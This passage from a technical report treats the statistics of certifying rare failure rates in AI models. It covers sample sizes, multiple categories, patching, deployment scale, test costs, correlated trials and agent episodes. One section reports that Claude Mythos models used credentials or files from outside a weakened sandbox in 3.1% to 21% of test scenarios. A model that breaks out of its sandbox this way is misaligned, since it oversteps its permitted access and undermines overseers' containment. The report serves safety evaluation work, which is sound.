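With no failures, this bound is 3/n + p1. A tester who set p1 at 1 in 100,000 and has seen 50,000 clean trials can report a bound of 7 in 100,000, compared with 6 in 100,000 from the rule of three. The bound is looser, but the tester can continue, stop or publish at any point without having named a target. With p1 at a tenth of the target, certification takes 11% more trials than the fixed plan if there are no failures, 24% more if there is one and 42% more if there are three.

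Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, use intervals of this kind to estimate a language model's average score on a test set. They warn that with repeated evaluations by the ordinary method, the chance of at least one wrong conclusion approaches certainty. The number of test questions their method needs grows in proportion to

[ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε)] / ε²,

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted risk of a wrong interval. The term ln ln(1/ε) is the cost of being able to look at any time, and it grows very slowly, from about 1.5 at a margin of 1% to 2.6 at a margin of one in a million. Wang and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in general.

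In experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o on three benchmarks, Cer-Eval used 20% to 40% fewer questions than the full test sets at a similar level of error. Part of the reduction comes from concentrating on groups of questions where the model's results vary most.

The 1/ε² formula is a poor guide to certifying rare failures. It assumes only that each score lies between 0 and 1, so it allows for much more variation than occurs when nearly all the results are the same. At a margin of 1 in 10,000, 1/ε² is 100 million, but 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

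A tester who expects to look at the results only a few times can use a simpler fix. Choi and colleagues advise dividing the accepted risk among the planned looks before the first run. If a tester accepts a 5% risk and splits it equally between two looks, each look has a risk of 2.5%, and passing at the first look requires 3.69/p0 trials without a failure.

### Twenty categories of failure

A developer may want to certify separate limits for harms such as dangerous medical advice, leaked personal data and help with weapons. If it tests 20 categories at 95% confidence each, it cannot claim 95% confidence in the whole list. If the true rate in every category is just over its limit and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one category wrongly passes.

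The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk by the number of categories. If the total accepted risk is 5% and there are 20 categories, each gets 0.25%. Since −ln(0.0025) is 5.99, each category needs about 6/p0 clean trials instead of 3/p0. If the tester can score the same trials for every category, testing all 20 takes only about twice as many trials as testing one. If each category needs its own prompts, the total rises to about 120/p0.

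A developer who will issue a single certificate only if all 20 categories pass does not need the correction, because a system that exceeds the limit in one category would still have to pass that category's test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The developer needs the correction when certifying whichever categories happen to pass.

The larger problem is the loss of statistical power. Suppose a system fails at a tenth of the limit p0 in each of 20 categories, with separate prompts for each. Its chance of having no failures in any category is about 1 in 400 with 3/p0 trials per category, and about 1 in 160,000 with 6/p0. To give this system a 91% chance of passing everything with the Bonferroni correction, the tester has to allow up to five failures per category and run about 15.2/p0 trials in each. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, that is about 304,000 trials in total.

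Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive both the Bonferroni correction and one based on Simes' test, which is less strict. In its original form, Simes' test can show only that at least one of the capabilities is absent, without identifying which.

The correction can decide a close case. GS and colleagues tested each controller under nine combinations of sensor and motor noise, with 10,000 trials of each, and divided a 10% risk of error by nine. One controller for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of trials without added noise, below the 5% limit, but its corrected upper bound was 5.10%, so it was not certified. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the controller would have passed. The correction was appropriate because GS and colleagues wanted to map the conditions in which each controller could be trusted, and nine uncorrected tests would have given a controller nine chances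 to pass by luck.

### Fixing a failure and carrying on

Developers should fix any failure a test finds, but it is a mistake to then drop that failure from the record and continue the count. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 trials and the plan is 3,000 clean trials. A developer sees 2,900 clean trials and then a failure, patches the model, runs 100 more clean trials and reports 3,000. The released system has had only 100 trials, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%, thirty times the limit.

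The old trials would be good evidence if the patch had changed nothing else, but then the failure would have to count too. If a patch has no effect and the developer discards one failure, the system passes with up to one failure in 3,000 trials. A system exactly at the limit then has a 20% chance of passing instead of 5%. After two ineffective patches, the chance is 42%. If the developer is willing to keep patching indefinitely, every system passes.

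Some patches can only remove failures. A filter that only blocks certain outputs may block harmless replies, but it cannot make the system produce new dangerous ones. If only dangerous outputs count as failures, the test record from before the patch still gives a valid upper bound on the patched system's failure rate, provided that the developer counts the failure that prompted the patch. With one failure, that bound is 4.74/n.

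Retraining gives no such assurance. Choi and colleagues found that altering part of a training recipe could greatly change its failure rate. With different training settings, the share of failed Mistral-7B runs fell from 21% to 2%. A recipe for another model, BERT-base, had no failures in 59 runs on question-answering data but failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue data. Both changes were larger than a typical patch, and the trials were training runs, not model replies. Choi and colleagues conclude that each new recipe needs its own count.

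A developer who expects several rounds of repair can plan for them by restarting the count and tightening the test after each one. If the accepted risk is 2.5% for the first version and halves with each later one, the total never exceeds 5%, however many versions there are. The first version then needs 3.69/p0 clean trials, the second 4.38/p0 and the third 5.08/p0.

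## How many tests a deployment-scale claim takes

A limit on the number of failures in use becomes a target rate when a tester divides it by the deployment volume. If N queries are to bring at most M expected failures, the failure rate must be at most M/N, and the rule of three gives the length of the test:

n ≈ 3 / (M/N) = 3N/M.

For a system that answers 100 million queries a day, it takes about 300 million tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system averages at most one failure a day. Showing an average of at most one failure a year, or one in 36.5 billion queries, takes about 110 billion tests without a failure.

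A test much smaller than the deployment can therefore support only a large M. A tester who runs a million queries, or 1% of a day's traffic, can at best show that the system averages no more than 300 failures a day. Bringing M down to one takes a test three times as large as the deployment. Even then, M is an average, so if failures are independent, a system that averages exactly one a day will have two or more on about 26% of days.

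### A small chance of any failure

For a harm that must not happen at all, the tester wants to limit the chance of even one failure in N queries. If that chance is to be at most 5%, the highest acceptable failure rate p satisfies (1 − p)^N = 0.95. The test must be long enough that a system with this rate would pass only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both equations and dividing one by the other removes p:

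n/N = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4.

Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in N deployment uses is at most 5% takes about 58N trials with no failures. A 5% chance of any failure corresponds to about 0.051 expected failures, and the rule of three gives 3/0.051, or about 58, trials per use. A 1% limit would take about 298N trials, and a 50% limit about 4.3N.

The two 5% figures measure different risks. One is the risk that a bad system passes the test, and the other is the risk of a failure in use if the system's failure rate is the highest that the test has not ruled out. Using that highest rate is cautious. A Bayesian calculation that averages over all possible rates, treating them as equally likely before testing, gives about 19N tests.

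| Claim about a system with 100 million queries a day | Highest failure rate allowed | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10,000 expected failures a day | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| At most 100 expected failures a day | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| At most 1 expected failure a day | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
| At most 1 expected failure a year | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 110 billion |
| Under a 5% chance of any failure in a day | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.8 billion |
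| Under a 5% chance of any failure in a year | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 2.1 trillion |

All of these are minimum figures, with no allowance for a failure during the test.

The tester can reduce N by counting only the queries that could cause the harm. In the earlier example, people make 1,000 real attempts a day to get help with a weapon, so N is 1,000 for one day. Showing that the chance of any success in a day is under 5% then takes about 58,000 clean trials instead of 5.8 billion. Showing the same for a year takes about 21 million. But those trials have to resemble the real attempts, which are harder to collect or imitate than ordinary queries.

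### What the tests cost

Developers sell access to their models by the token, a piece of text usually somewhat shorter than a word. In Broadwater's experiments, each reply used about 600 input tokens and 300 output tokens, and the model that graded it read about 800 tokens and wrote about 100.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's price list, *Pricing*, gave $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. Customers who can wait for their results pay half. At that rate, a Fable 5.2 reply of the size Broadwater used costs 0.84 cents and grading it with Opus 5.5 costs 0.26 cents, a total of 1.1 cents. At roughly one cent per trial, certifying a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ costs $30,000 and certifying 10⁻⁹ costs $30 million.

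Small models cost far less to test. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. With Haiku both answering and grading, a trial costs about 0.017 cents, so the 300 million tests needed to certify a rate of one failure a day cost about $51,000. Longer answers raise the cost. If Fable 5.2 wrote 3,000 tokens per reply instead of 300, each trial would cost about 6.5 cents.

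A long agent task costs much more, because the model rereads its record of the work at every step. Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session with Opus 5.5 costs $0.58. Over 300 tool calls, an agent that writes 200 tokens per call and whose record grows steadily to 100,000 tokens would reread about 15 million tokens. Even with rereading heavily discounted to $0.20 per million tokens for Opus 5.5, the whole task would cost about $4.70.

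| Kind of trial | Cost of one trial | 3 million trials (10⁻⁶) | 3 billion trials (10⁻⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply from Haiku 5.5, graded by Haiku 5.5 | $0.00017 | $510 | $510,000 |
| Short reply from Fable 5.2, graded by Opus 5.5 | about $0.01 | $30,000 | $30 million |
| One-hour coding session, Opus 5.5 | $0.58 | $1.7 million | $1.7 billion |
| Task of 300 tool calls, Opus 5.5 | about $5 | $15 million | $15 billion |

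An outside auditor would pay these list prices, but a developer pays only for its own computing, so it is more useful to compare the developer's testing costs with the cost of running the service. A test for at most one failure a day takes as many queries as three days of use, so it costs about as much as running the service for three days, plus grading. That is under 1% of a year's running costs. A test for at most one failure a year costs about as much as running the service for three years. Cheaper tokens reduce the costs of the test and the service together, so these proportions stay the same.

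### Time, reviewers and test inputs

If a developer can test a model as fast as it serves customers, at 100 million queries a day, 3 million short replies take about 43 minutes and 3 billion take 30 days. But the model may not stay on the market long enough for a longer test to be useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the tests on Claude Fable 5.1, is dated 1 September. The company announced the next version 69 days later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At 100 million queries a day, a model answers 6.9 billion in 69 days. Showing that the expected number of failures in that time is at most one would take 207 days of testing at the same speed, and showing that the chance of any failure is under 5% would take about 11 years.

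Three million one-hour agent tasks would take 342 years to run one after another, or 12.5 days with 10,000 running at once.

Human review can cost more than running the model. If a person needs a minute to read each reply, 3 million replies take 50,000 hours, or about a year's work for 28 people. At $30 an hour that is $1.5 million, fifty times the cost of the tokens. Developers can instead have a model grade every reply and ask people to check only the ones it flags. If the model wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, people have 3,000 replies to read, which takes about 50 hours. This works only if the grading model very rarely misses a real failure.

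The tester also needs many different inputs. Broadwater's largest runs had 9,000 replies per model but only 90 different prompts, each sampled 100 times. Repeating a prompt is easy, but repeats carry less information than new prompts if the model's failures cluster on a few of them. For 3 million independent trials, the tester needs close to 3 million separate inputs drawn from real use or a good imitation of it.

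### The sizes of existing tests

The test sets in common use are far smaller than any of these figures. Kaur compared eight, ranging from XSTest, with 250 prompts, to a subset of SafetyBench, with 2,100. HarmBench, which like AdvBench consists of harmful requests, has 400. The sets do not all measure the same thing. XSTest's prompts are harmless requests that a model should not refuse, and SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions. Kaur calls putting them on one scale a deliberate simplification and defends it by arguing that people cite all eight for the same kind of claim about deployment.

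Seven of the eight sets have at least the 299 prompts needed to certify a 1% failure rate, and none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. Kaur's table gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate would finish a test without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 5,000 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
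| 10⁻³ | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

At one failure in a million, a rate the table does not cover, even 100,000 trials would have a 90% chance of showing none.

At 100 million queries a day, the 0.57% bound from a clean run on AdvBench allows about 570,000 failures a day, and a clean run on the largest of the eight sets allows about 143,000. A clean run of 9,000, the size of Broadwater's, would allow about 33,000. Even a clean run of about 1.3 million conversations, the size of OpenAI's study, would only limit the rate to about one failure in 430,000 conversations.

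The sets are even less suited to comparing models. Kaur simulated an old model that fails 1% of the time and a new one that fails half as often. XSTest's 250 prompts detected the improvement in 15% of simulations, AdvBench in 23% and the SafetyBench subset in 59%. The old model had to fail 8% of the time before half of the sets were large enough to detect the improvement reliably. Kaur's only real inputs were the sizes of the sets. She assumed the failure rates because published estimates for leading models are scarce. She considers her broad conclusions reliable, but not the exact percentages.

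### Clean records and single failures

When Kaur compares two candidate failure rates, p and p/2, a record of n clean trials is more probable at the lower rate by a factor of about

e^(np/2).

A run of 520 trials with no failures is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%. The same comparison between half the rate and the full rate gives a ratio of only 1.03 when the full rate is 10⁻⁴ and 1.003 when it is 10⁻⁵, so at 10⁻⁵ the trials give almost no reason to prefer the lower rate.

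When failures are so rare that a test would probably find none, finding exactly one is almost twice as probable at a failure rate of p as at p/2, however long the test is. For p = 10⁻⁴, one failure in 520 trials is 1.95 times as probable at p as at p/2. The two rates would be equally well supported if the test reached about 13,900 trials with no second failure.

Kaur calculates that for 520 trials, one failure and a clean record carry equal weight as evidence at a rate of 0.13%. Below that rate, one failure is stronger evidence for the higher rate than a clean record is for the lower, and above it the clean record is stronger. The equal-weight rate is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so for 100,000 trials it is about 7 in a million.

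Kaur presents this as an answer to critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless, since in tests for common harms a clean record can outweigh a failure. That is true only in a narrow range of rates. With 520 trials, once p is above about 0.27%, a single failure also favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would usually have produced more than one. The two results then differ only in how strongly they support the lower rate. A clean run does not cancel a dangerous output found some other way. Kaur treats reproducible dangerous outputs separately, because they show that the model can produce them, and no number of clean trials can show that it cannot.

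### Is there a rate that no test can certify?

From the same formula, Kaur derives a lowest rate that clean trials can say anything useful about. Suppose the evaluator can afford at most n_max trials and wants the result to favour p/2 over p by a factor of at least F. Then p must be at least about

2 ln(F) / n_max.

For F = 2 and 100,000 trials, this is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about one failure in 72,000. For F = 100, the standard Kaur derives for a cautious regulator, it is about 9 × 10⁻⁵. She says that for any rarer harm, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

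The algebra is correct, but the limit depends on the budget, and the 100,000 trials are an assumption. Kaur writes that certification below the limit is "infeasible in principle within any cost structure resembling current budgets", but for ordinary chat, token costs are not the obstacle. At a cent each, 100,000 short replies cost $1,000. Spending $30,000 on 3 million trials would lower the limit to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and spending $30 million would lower it to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

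The claim is more convincing for the catastrophic harms it is mainly about. Kaur's limit counts independent trials, and 100,000 realistic, distinct attempts to get help with a pathogen would be much harder to write than to run. If each took a specialist a day to write, at $1,000 a day, they would cost $100 million. Kaur does not say that any particular harm falls below the limit, because nobody has reliable figures for how often models produce such help.

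Her standard of F = 2 is also lenient. A model that fails at her limiting rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ has a 25% chance of completing 100,000 trials without a failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, 100,000 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁵, about twice her limit.

Kaur notes that her limit applies to whatever the grader counts as a failure. A stricter grader that also flags borderline replies would record a higher failure rate, which might be high enough to test, but the test would then support a different claim. If the grader flags fewer than one reply in 10,000, the rate of seriously harmful replies must also be below one in 10,000. To show that it is below one in a million, a tester needs to know what fraction of flagged replies are seriously harmful.

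### Testing by campaign

Kaur's formula is less restrictive for testers who adapt their attacks to the model's answers. She counts a campaign of such attacks as one trial, because each prompt depends on the replies to the previous ones. Counting a 100-prompt campaign as 100 trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

In her example, a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a model with the dangerous capability and 10% of the time against a model without it. A failed campaign is then nine times as probable if the model lacks the capability (90% against 10%), and two failed campaigns are 81 times as probable. A tester using a fixed set of prompts to distinguish failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to get the same evidence as one failed campaign.

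The second success rate, against safe models, matters as much as the first. If it is 85%, five failed campaigns in a row favour the safe model by a factor of only 7.6, less than a single failed campaign does in the first example. A high attack success rate alone therefore does not make a failed attack informative. To measure the first rate, the tester needs a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the rate. Her own rates are illustrative, not measured.

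Campaigns by skilled attackers can show that a model probably lacks a capability, or at least that such attackers rarely bring it out. They do not measure how many failures there will be in 100 million ordinary queries, which is the question in the table of deployment claims.

Kaur says that her limit would change if someone found an adaptive method for which the number of tests grew more slowly than 1/p as failures became rarer, and she calls this the most important open question about her result. For ordinary software, Ray and Thakkar combine sampling with analysis of the program's code. In one of their examples, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.57% of its inputs. A solver proves that the other 99.43% are safe, so the tester samples only inputs of 50 or more, where each run is about 175 times as informative. In their experiments on programs with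 rare, concentrated failures, the method needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling. It requires integer inputs with a known distribution and code simple enough for a solver to analyse, so it does not work for a language model that answers free text.

### Zero counts in system cards

Kaur also reviewed nine documents that developers published with their models between 2023 and 2025. Only one result in them gave the exact numbers of failures and trials for a harm that either happened or did not. She describes this review as preliminary.

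Even exact counts can be hard to use. Kaur reports that in the 2023 model card for Claude 2, 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, so the rate that matters for deployment is the rate per response. Anthropic sampled 1,640 responses, five per prompt, and did not say how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, and the observed rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

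A report of zero failures supports no upper bound on the failure rate unless it includes the number of trials. In September 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its summary reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards), but does not give the number of attempts testers made. If there were 300 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success is 1% per attempt. With 30,000 attempts, it is one in 10,000. If each trial was instead a campaign, and there were 20 campaigns, the bound is 14% per campaign.

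Anthropic ran the next version, Mythos 5.2, through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, or about 56 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% interval runs from about 2.4% to 4.0%. Opus 5.5 used outside credentials or files in 3.3%, a difference of three or four scenarios that could easily be chance. The drop from 21% for Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be chance.

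Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so these figures don't estimate how often the model breaks out in real use. If Mythos 5.2 had escaped in none of the 1,800, the upper bound on its escape rate would have been about one in 600 scenarios of this kind. To certify a rate of one in a million under the same conditions, Anthropic would have needed about 1,700 times as many scenarios.

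## When trials are not independent

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 prompts, samples a model 1,000 times on each and sees no failures. If the million replies are independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million. But if each prompt either always causes a failure or never does, one reply to a prompt shows whether the other 999 are failures. The tester then has only 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 3 in 1,000.

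At 95% confidence, the average failure rate on those 1,000 prompts is below 3 in a million, whether or not some prompts are riskier than others. The 0.3% bound applies to the deployment distribution from which the tester drew the prompts, which is the distribution a certificate covers.

Real prompts usually lead to failure in some responses but not all. In one of the four flagged Claude 2 cases that Kaur discusses, about half of the sampled responses failed.

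### The design effect

Statisticians call a group of related trials a cluster. Here a cluster is all the replies to one prompt, but it could also be all the prompts written from one template or all the runs of one agent task. With m trials in each cluster, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two trials in the same cluster. If every prompt has the same failure rate, ρ is 0. If all the replies to a prompt always have the same result, ρ is 1. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information.

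With 1,000 prompts, 1,000 samples of each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 100.9, so the million replies are equivalent to about 9,900 independent ones. Sampling the same prompts further barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ, which is 10,000 here.

Several studies measured ρ. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested how far Google's Gemini models go to please users. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examined which people language models name. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) asked models many questions built from each of a set of industrial maintenance rules. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran each agent task five times.

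| Study | Cluster | Trials per cluster | ρ | Trials | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keough | prompt | about 25 | 0.17 | 8,830 | about 1,700 |
| *Who Gets Named* | prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 2,400 | 407 |
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | agent task | 5 | 0.78 | 435 | about 106 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | maintenance rule | about 45 | 0.90 | about 5,200 | 127 to 133 |

None of these figures is for a rare, dangerous failure, and ρ varies too much between studies for a tester to reuse a value from another study. At temperature 0, where a model nearly always repeats itself, ρ is close to 1. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, had 225 questions and 6,750 runs per model. Counting every run as independent would have made its standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

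Repeated grades of the same item are also not independent. When models rated the same item ten times, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found on one benchmark that the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

Testers cannot estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every result is the same and there is no variation within or between clusters to compare. They have to either estimate ρ from a more common failure and assume that the rare one behaves similarly, or set ρ to 1 and count all samples of a prompt as one trial.

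### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model gives every prompt its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution whose shape between 0 and 1 depends on two parameters, a and b. The average failure rate is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). When a and b are both small, most prompts nearly always fail or nearly never do. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) used a = b = 0.5, which makes ρ equal to 0.5, as its starting assumption about how often a model refuses each of 100 harmful requests.

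The chance that one prompt has no failures in m samples is

∏ (b + j)/(a + b + j), multiplying over j from 0 to m − 1.

The chance of a clean test is the chance that one prompt produces no failures, raised to the power of the number of prompts. With ρ fixed, the upper bound is the average failure rate at which the chance of a clean test is 5%. For 1,000 prompts with 1,000 samples each and ρ = 0.1, the bound is about 7 in 100,000. Putting the effective sample size of 9,900 into the rule of three gives about 30 in 100,000, more than four times as high.

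The two answers differ because the design effect corrects only the variance of the failure count. The bound after a clean test depends on the chance of zero failures, which depends on how risk is spread over the prompts. If most prompts never fail and a few fail 10% of the time, ρ is again about 0.1, but a thousand samples would almost certainly expose any risky prompt. A clean test then shows that at most 0.3% of prompts are risky, so the failure rate is at most a tenth of that, or 30 in 100,000. The beta distribution spreads the same average rate over more prompts, many with much lower rates, and the test is more likely to catch at least one of them.

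Kaur therefore calls the effective sample size a rough guide when used in a binomial formula. The Clopper-Pearson interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, but an effective sample size usually isn't one. She recommends publishing the exact interval for the actual n and k alongside an interval from a method that models the clustering, such as the beta-binomial. When a test for rare failures finds none, using the effective sample size errs on the side of caution, provided that ρ is right.

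### A fresh input for every trial

Failures usually concentrate on a small share of inputs, but the binomial bound still holds if each trial independently draws a new input from the deployment distribution. Suppose one input in a million always causes a failure and the rest never do. Each trial then has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and three million trials all pass about 5% of the time. The result would be the same if every input failed once in a million attempts. The correlation in the earlier example came from using each prompt 1,000 times.

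A tester who can afford a million replies should therefore spend them on a million different prompts, if prompts are free. They often are not. If a new prompt costs c₁ and each graded reply costs c₂, the number of samples per prompt that gives the most precise estimate for the money is

m = √[(c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If each new prompt costs $1 and each reply costs one cent, the most efficient number of samples per prompt is 30 when ρ, the correlation between replies to the same prompt, is 0.1, and about eight when ρ is 0.63.

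Inputs can also be new without being independent. The maintenance questions in *DiagnosticIQ* were all different, but about 5,200 of them provided only about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for the rules that questions shared widened the margin of error on a model's score from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and no difference between the closest leading models remained statistically significant. A developer who generates a million prompts from 200 templates could have the same problem.

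### What repeated sampling finds

Broadwater argues that testing each prompt only a few times hides failures. With three samples for each of 90 prompts, two small models, Gemma 3n E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, had nearly equal safety scores of 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 samples per prompt, Gemma failed in 19.5% of replies and GPT-OSS in 7.8%. This difference matters, but the larger number of samples cannot be the main reason it appeared, because three samples per prompt estimate the same average as 100, only less precisely. Gemma's replies in the longer test would score about 0.88 on the shorter test's scale, compared with 0.978 in the shorter test itself. Something else, such as the scoring, probably differed between the tests.

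A larger study, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), distinguishes the average failure rate from the number of prompts that can fail. Broadwater and Broadwater ran two models five times on each of 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench, then ran a separate test with 150 samples per prompt.

| Model | Failure rate, 5 samples | Failure rate, 150 samples | Prompts that failed, 5 samples | Prompts that failed, 150 samples |
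|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.50% | 7.54% | 771 | 1,554 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.63% | 0.63% | 84 | 290 |

The failure rate barely changed, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of producing no failures in five samples and a 22% chance of producing none in 150.

These figures can also be used to check the beta-binomial model. Fitted to Qwen's five-sample results, it gives a ρ of about 0.63 and predicts about 1,460 failing prompts at 150 samples, close to the 1,554 observed. For Gemma, it predicts about 210 but the test found 290, so it missed many prompts that fail rarely. With Qwen's ρ, the shorter test's 28,470 replies give as much information about the overall rate as about 8,100 independent trials. The longer test's 854,100 replies are equivalent to about 9,000, so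 thirty times as much testing added about 11% to that information.

The extra samples are more useful for finding prompts to investigate. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the five-sample results to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random tenth. They say the ranking is not a safety certificate, since a low rank does not show that a prompt is safe. Some of the hidden failures may be grading errors. A human reviewer agreed with the automated grader on 80% of 200 replies, and a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies would have a 78% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 150 safe replies.

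### Steps and episodes

An agent's errors are correlated within an episode, so multiplying its per-step success rates together can give a badly wrong result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of an error-free run falls below half at 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives this figure only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error makes another more likely.

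In software engineering tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. An agent that followed the software figures would err on about 4.8% of its steps, and about 21% of its 50-step runs would have no errors. If errors occurred independently at the same average rate, only about 9% would.

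*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found a larger difference in chains of 20 linked subtasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them separately, which would give it a 35% chance of passing all 20 if failures were independent, but it passed 72.7% of the chains. One reason is that the benchmark did not fully check the earlier subtasks in a chain. Another is that a model that can handle the early subtasks can usually handle the rest.

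Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that results on a set of research-engineering tasks fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. Under this pattern, an agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks. Ord does not know whether this holds for other kinds of task, and the results for chained subtasks are a reason for caution.

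It is safer to count each episode as one trial. If 10,000 independent episodes of 300 steps each contain no failures, the bound is 0.03% per episode, however the steps depend on one another. Treating the steps as 3 million independent trials gives a bound of one in a million per step, which multiplied by 300 is again 0.03% per episode. Counting steps helps only if the tester wants to make a claim about longer episodes, which requires the failure rate per step to stay the same as episodes get longer. Testing single steps from a clean starting point is riskier still, because with the software figures it would measure the 3.0% and miss the 40.4%.

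Episodes that repeat a task can be correlated. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats an evaluation as two draws, first a task and then an attempt at it. More attempts at the same task are no substitute for new tasks, even if the attempts look very different. In 60,000 runs on a set of coding tasks, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text. Yet in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, task differences accounted for 78% of the variance in the results of Anthropic's Sonnet model. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, and it passed 12 of those every time.

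### Correlated tests in software reliability

Engineers who certify safety-critical software have studied correlated tests for decades. A control system's inputs change gradually, so if a fault affects a whole region of inputs, the system can fail many times in a row while its inputs stay in that region. In the 1990s, Chen and Mills modelled this with a Markov chain, in which the probability of each result depends on the previous one.

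Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use an earlier model of this kind by Klotz. It has two parameters, the failure rate p and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n clean tests is

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(n−1),

which for rare failures is about e^(−n(1−λ)p). The 95% bound is therefore about 3/(n(1 − λ)). If λ = 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average and the tester needs ten times as many clean tests. If λ = 1, the system passes every test or fails every test, and no number of clean results lowers the bound.

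Salako and Zhao proved that, under certain conditions, an assessor can calculate a confidence level without assuming independence. The test must have no failures, and its results must follow Klotz's model. Before testing, the assessor must have a continuous probability distribution for the failure rate. The assessor must also assign one probability to successive results being positively correlated and another to their being negatively correlated. The prior probability that the system meets its failure-rate limit must be at least the probability of negative correlation and at most one minus the probability of positive correlation. The theorem then gives the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs, an approach called conservative Bayesian inference.

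In their main example, the limit is one failure in 10,000 demands, a target that assessors used for a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. One of their assessors starts 63% confident that the system meets the limit and puts a 5% chance on each kind of correlation. Their formula gives approximately:

| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are independent | Lowest confidence with 5% doubt |
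|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 17% |

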